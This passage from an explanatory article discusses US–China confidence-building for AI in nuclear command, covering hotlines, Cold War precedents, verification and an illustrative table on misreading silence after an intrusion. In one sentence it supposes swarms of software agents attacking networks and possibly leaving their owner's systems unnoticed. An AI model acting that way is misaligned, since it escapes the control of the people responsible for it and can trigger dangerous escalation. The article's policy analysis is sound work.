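He also acknowledges that such proposals may have little influence. An earlier joint report with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned about cyberattacks on nuclear command, and he notes that its points never appeared in official policy.

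The United States and China are also far from shared definitions of AI terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is one of two glossaries that American and Chinese teams wrote in parallel, which usefully let each side see what the other meant. However, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* mentions that the participants also agreed to stress human control over nuclear decisions, the principle that Biden and Xi endorsed. Outsiders can't tell how much the scholars influenced the leaders, but their idea was at least one that governments could accept.

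Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the new proposals. China's bureaucracy may find them easier to handle, because the arms control department of its foreign ministry is responsible for both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, responsibility is split among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Both governments worry about slowing themselves down. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing suspects that safety may become a pretext for denying it technology. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", which suggests he would be reluctant to give up much of it.

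### Confidence-building in the Cold War

War on the Rocks argues that the September agreement should be judged as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control, since it limits nothing and has no means of enforcement. There are some encouraging precedents for confidence-building measures.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to make dangerous encounters between their ships less likely. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American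 election.

These measures did not require trust. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) likewise attributes the survival of Brookings' own dialogue to mutual interest rather than trust. The superpowers added to their measures slowly over decades and kept many of them when relations were bad. But the measures were easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

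The Incidents at Sea Agreement had an advantage that an AI channel lacks. When two ships nearly collide, both crews see it and know which ships were involved. A swarm of software agents can attack a network without the victim knowing who runs them, and possibly without their owner knowing that they have left its systems.

### Whether anyone would answer

A hotline for AI incidents would be most useful in the first minutes, when one government needs to hear that the other's program has malfunctioned. But when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

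An unanswered hotline can do harm if one side expects an answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four in five intrusions by AI are accidents, that a government responsible for an accident explains itself in time in 90 per cent of cases, and that a deliberate attacker falsely claims an accident in half of cases.

| What the victim hears | Chance that the intrusion was an accident |
|---|---|
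| Nothing yet | 80% |
| An explanation | 88% |
| Silence after the expected time | 44% |

The explanation is only mildly reassuring, because a government that attacked deliberately may also call and claim it was an accident. Silence is alarming, but it means very little if the other government is slow and manages to explain only 10 per cent of its accidents in time. In that case, the chance of an accident is still 88 per cent. A victim who expected a prompt call would put it at 44 per cent and might retaliate for a malfunction.

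Officials could avoid this by agreeing in advance who may speak for each side and how fast. A duty officer allowed to send "we are investigating, this was not ordered" would be more useful than a president's private number. Experts could help decide which incidents justify a call, but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start or worsen a war. Xi's proposal of a crisis mechanism in Shenzhen suggests that China sees some value in communication, but the proposal would mean more if China let junior officers answer calls.

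### The problem of verification

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit a base and check how many warheads were on a missile. An inspector of AI would have to examine software inside a country's most secret networks, and the country could change that software the next day. War on the Rocks cites the difficulty of detecting cheating and countries' reluctance to disclose such software as reasons to expect little from formal arms control on AI.

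Sisson's limit on cyberattacks is close to impossible to check, because the victim can see the intrusion but not the person or program that began it. A rule that people must turn a launch key by hand might be easier to check. Engineers could show foreign visitors that a physical switch interrupts the circuit, although the visitors would have to believe that every other launcher works the same way. Governments could also publish how many people must agree before an alarm reaches the president, and rivals could compare this with what their spies tell them.

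How much a pledge needs inspectors depends on what a state would gain by cheating. Few leaders want to hand the launch decision to a computer, since they would give up power and might die from its mistakes. A pledge on launch can therefore survive without inspectors, because keeping it is mostly in each leader's interest. States would be more tempted to break a pledge on warning and planning, where faster software might give them an advantage in a crisis, and more tempted still to break one on access to a rival's command network. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of SIPRI called human control of nuclear use an important point of agreement between China and the United States, but she also noted signs that both were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, which the 2024 pledge allows.
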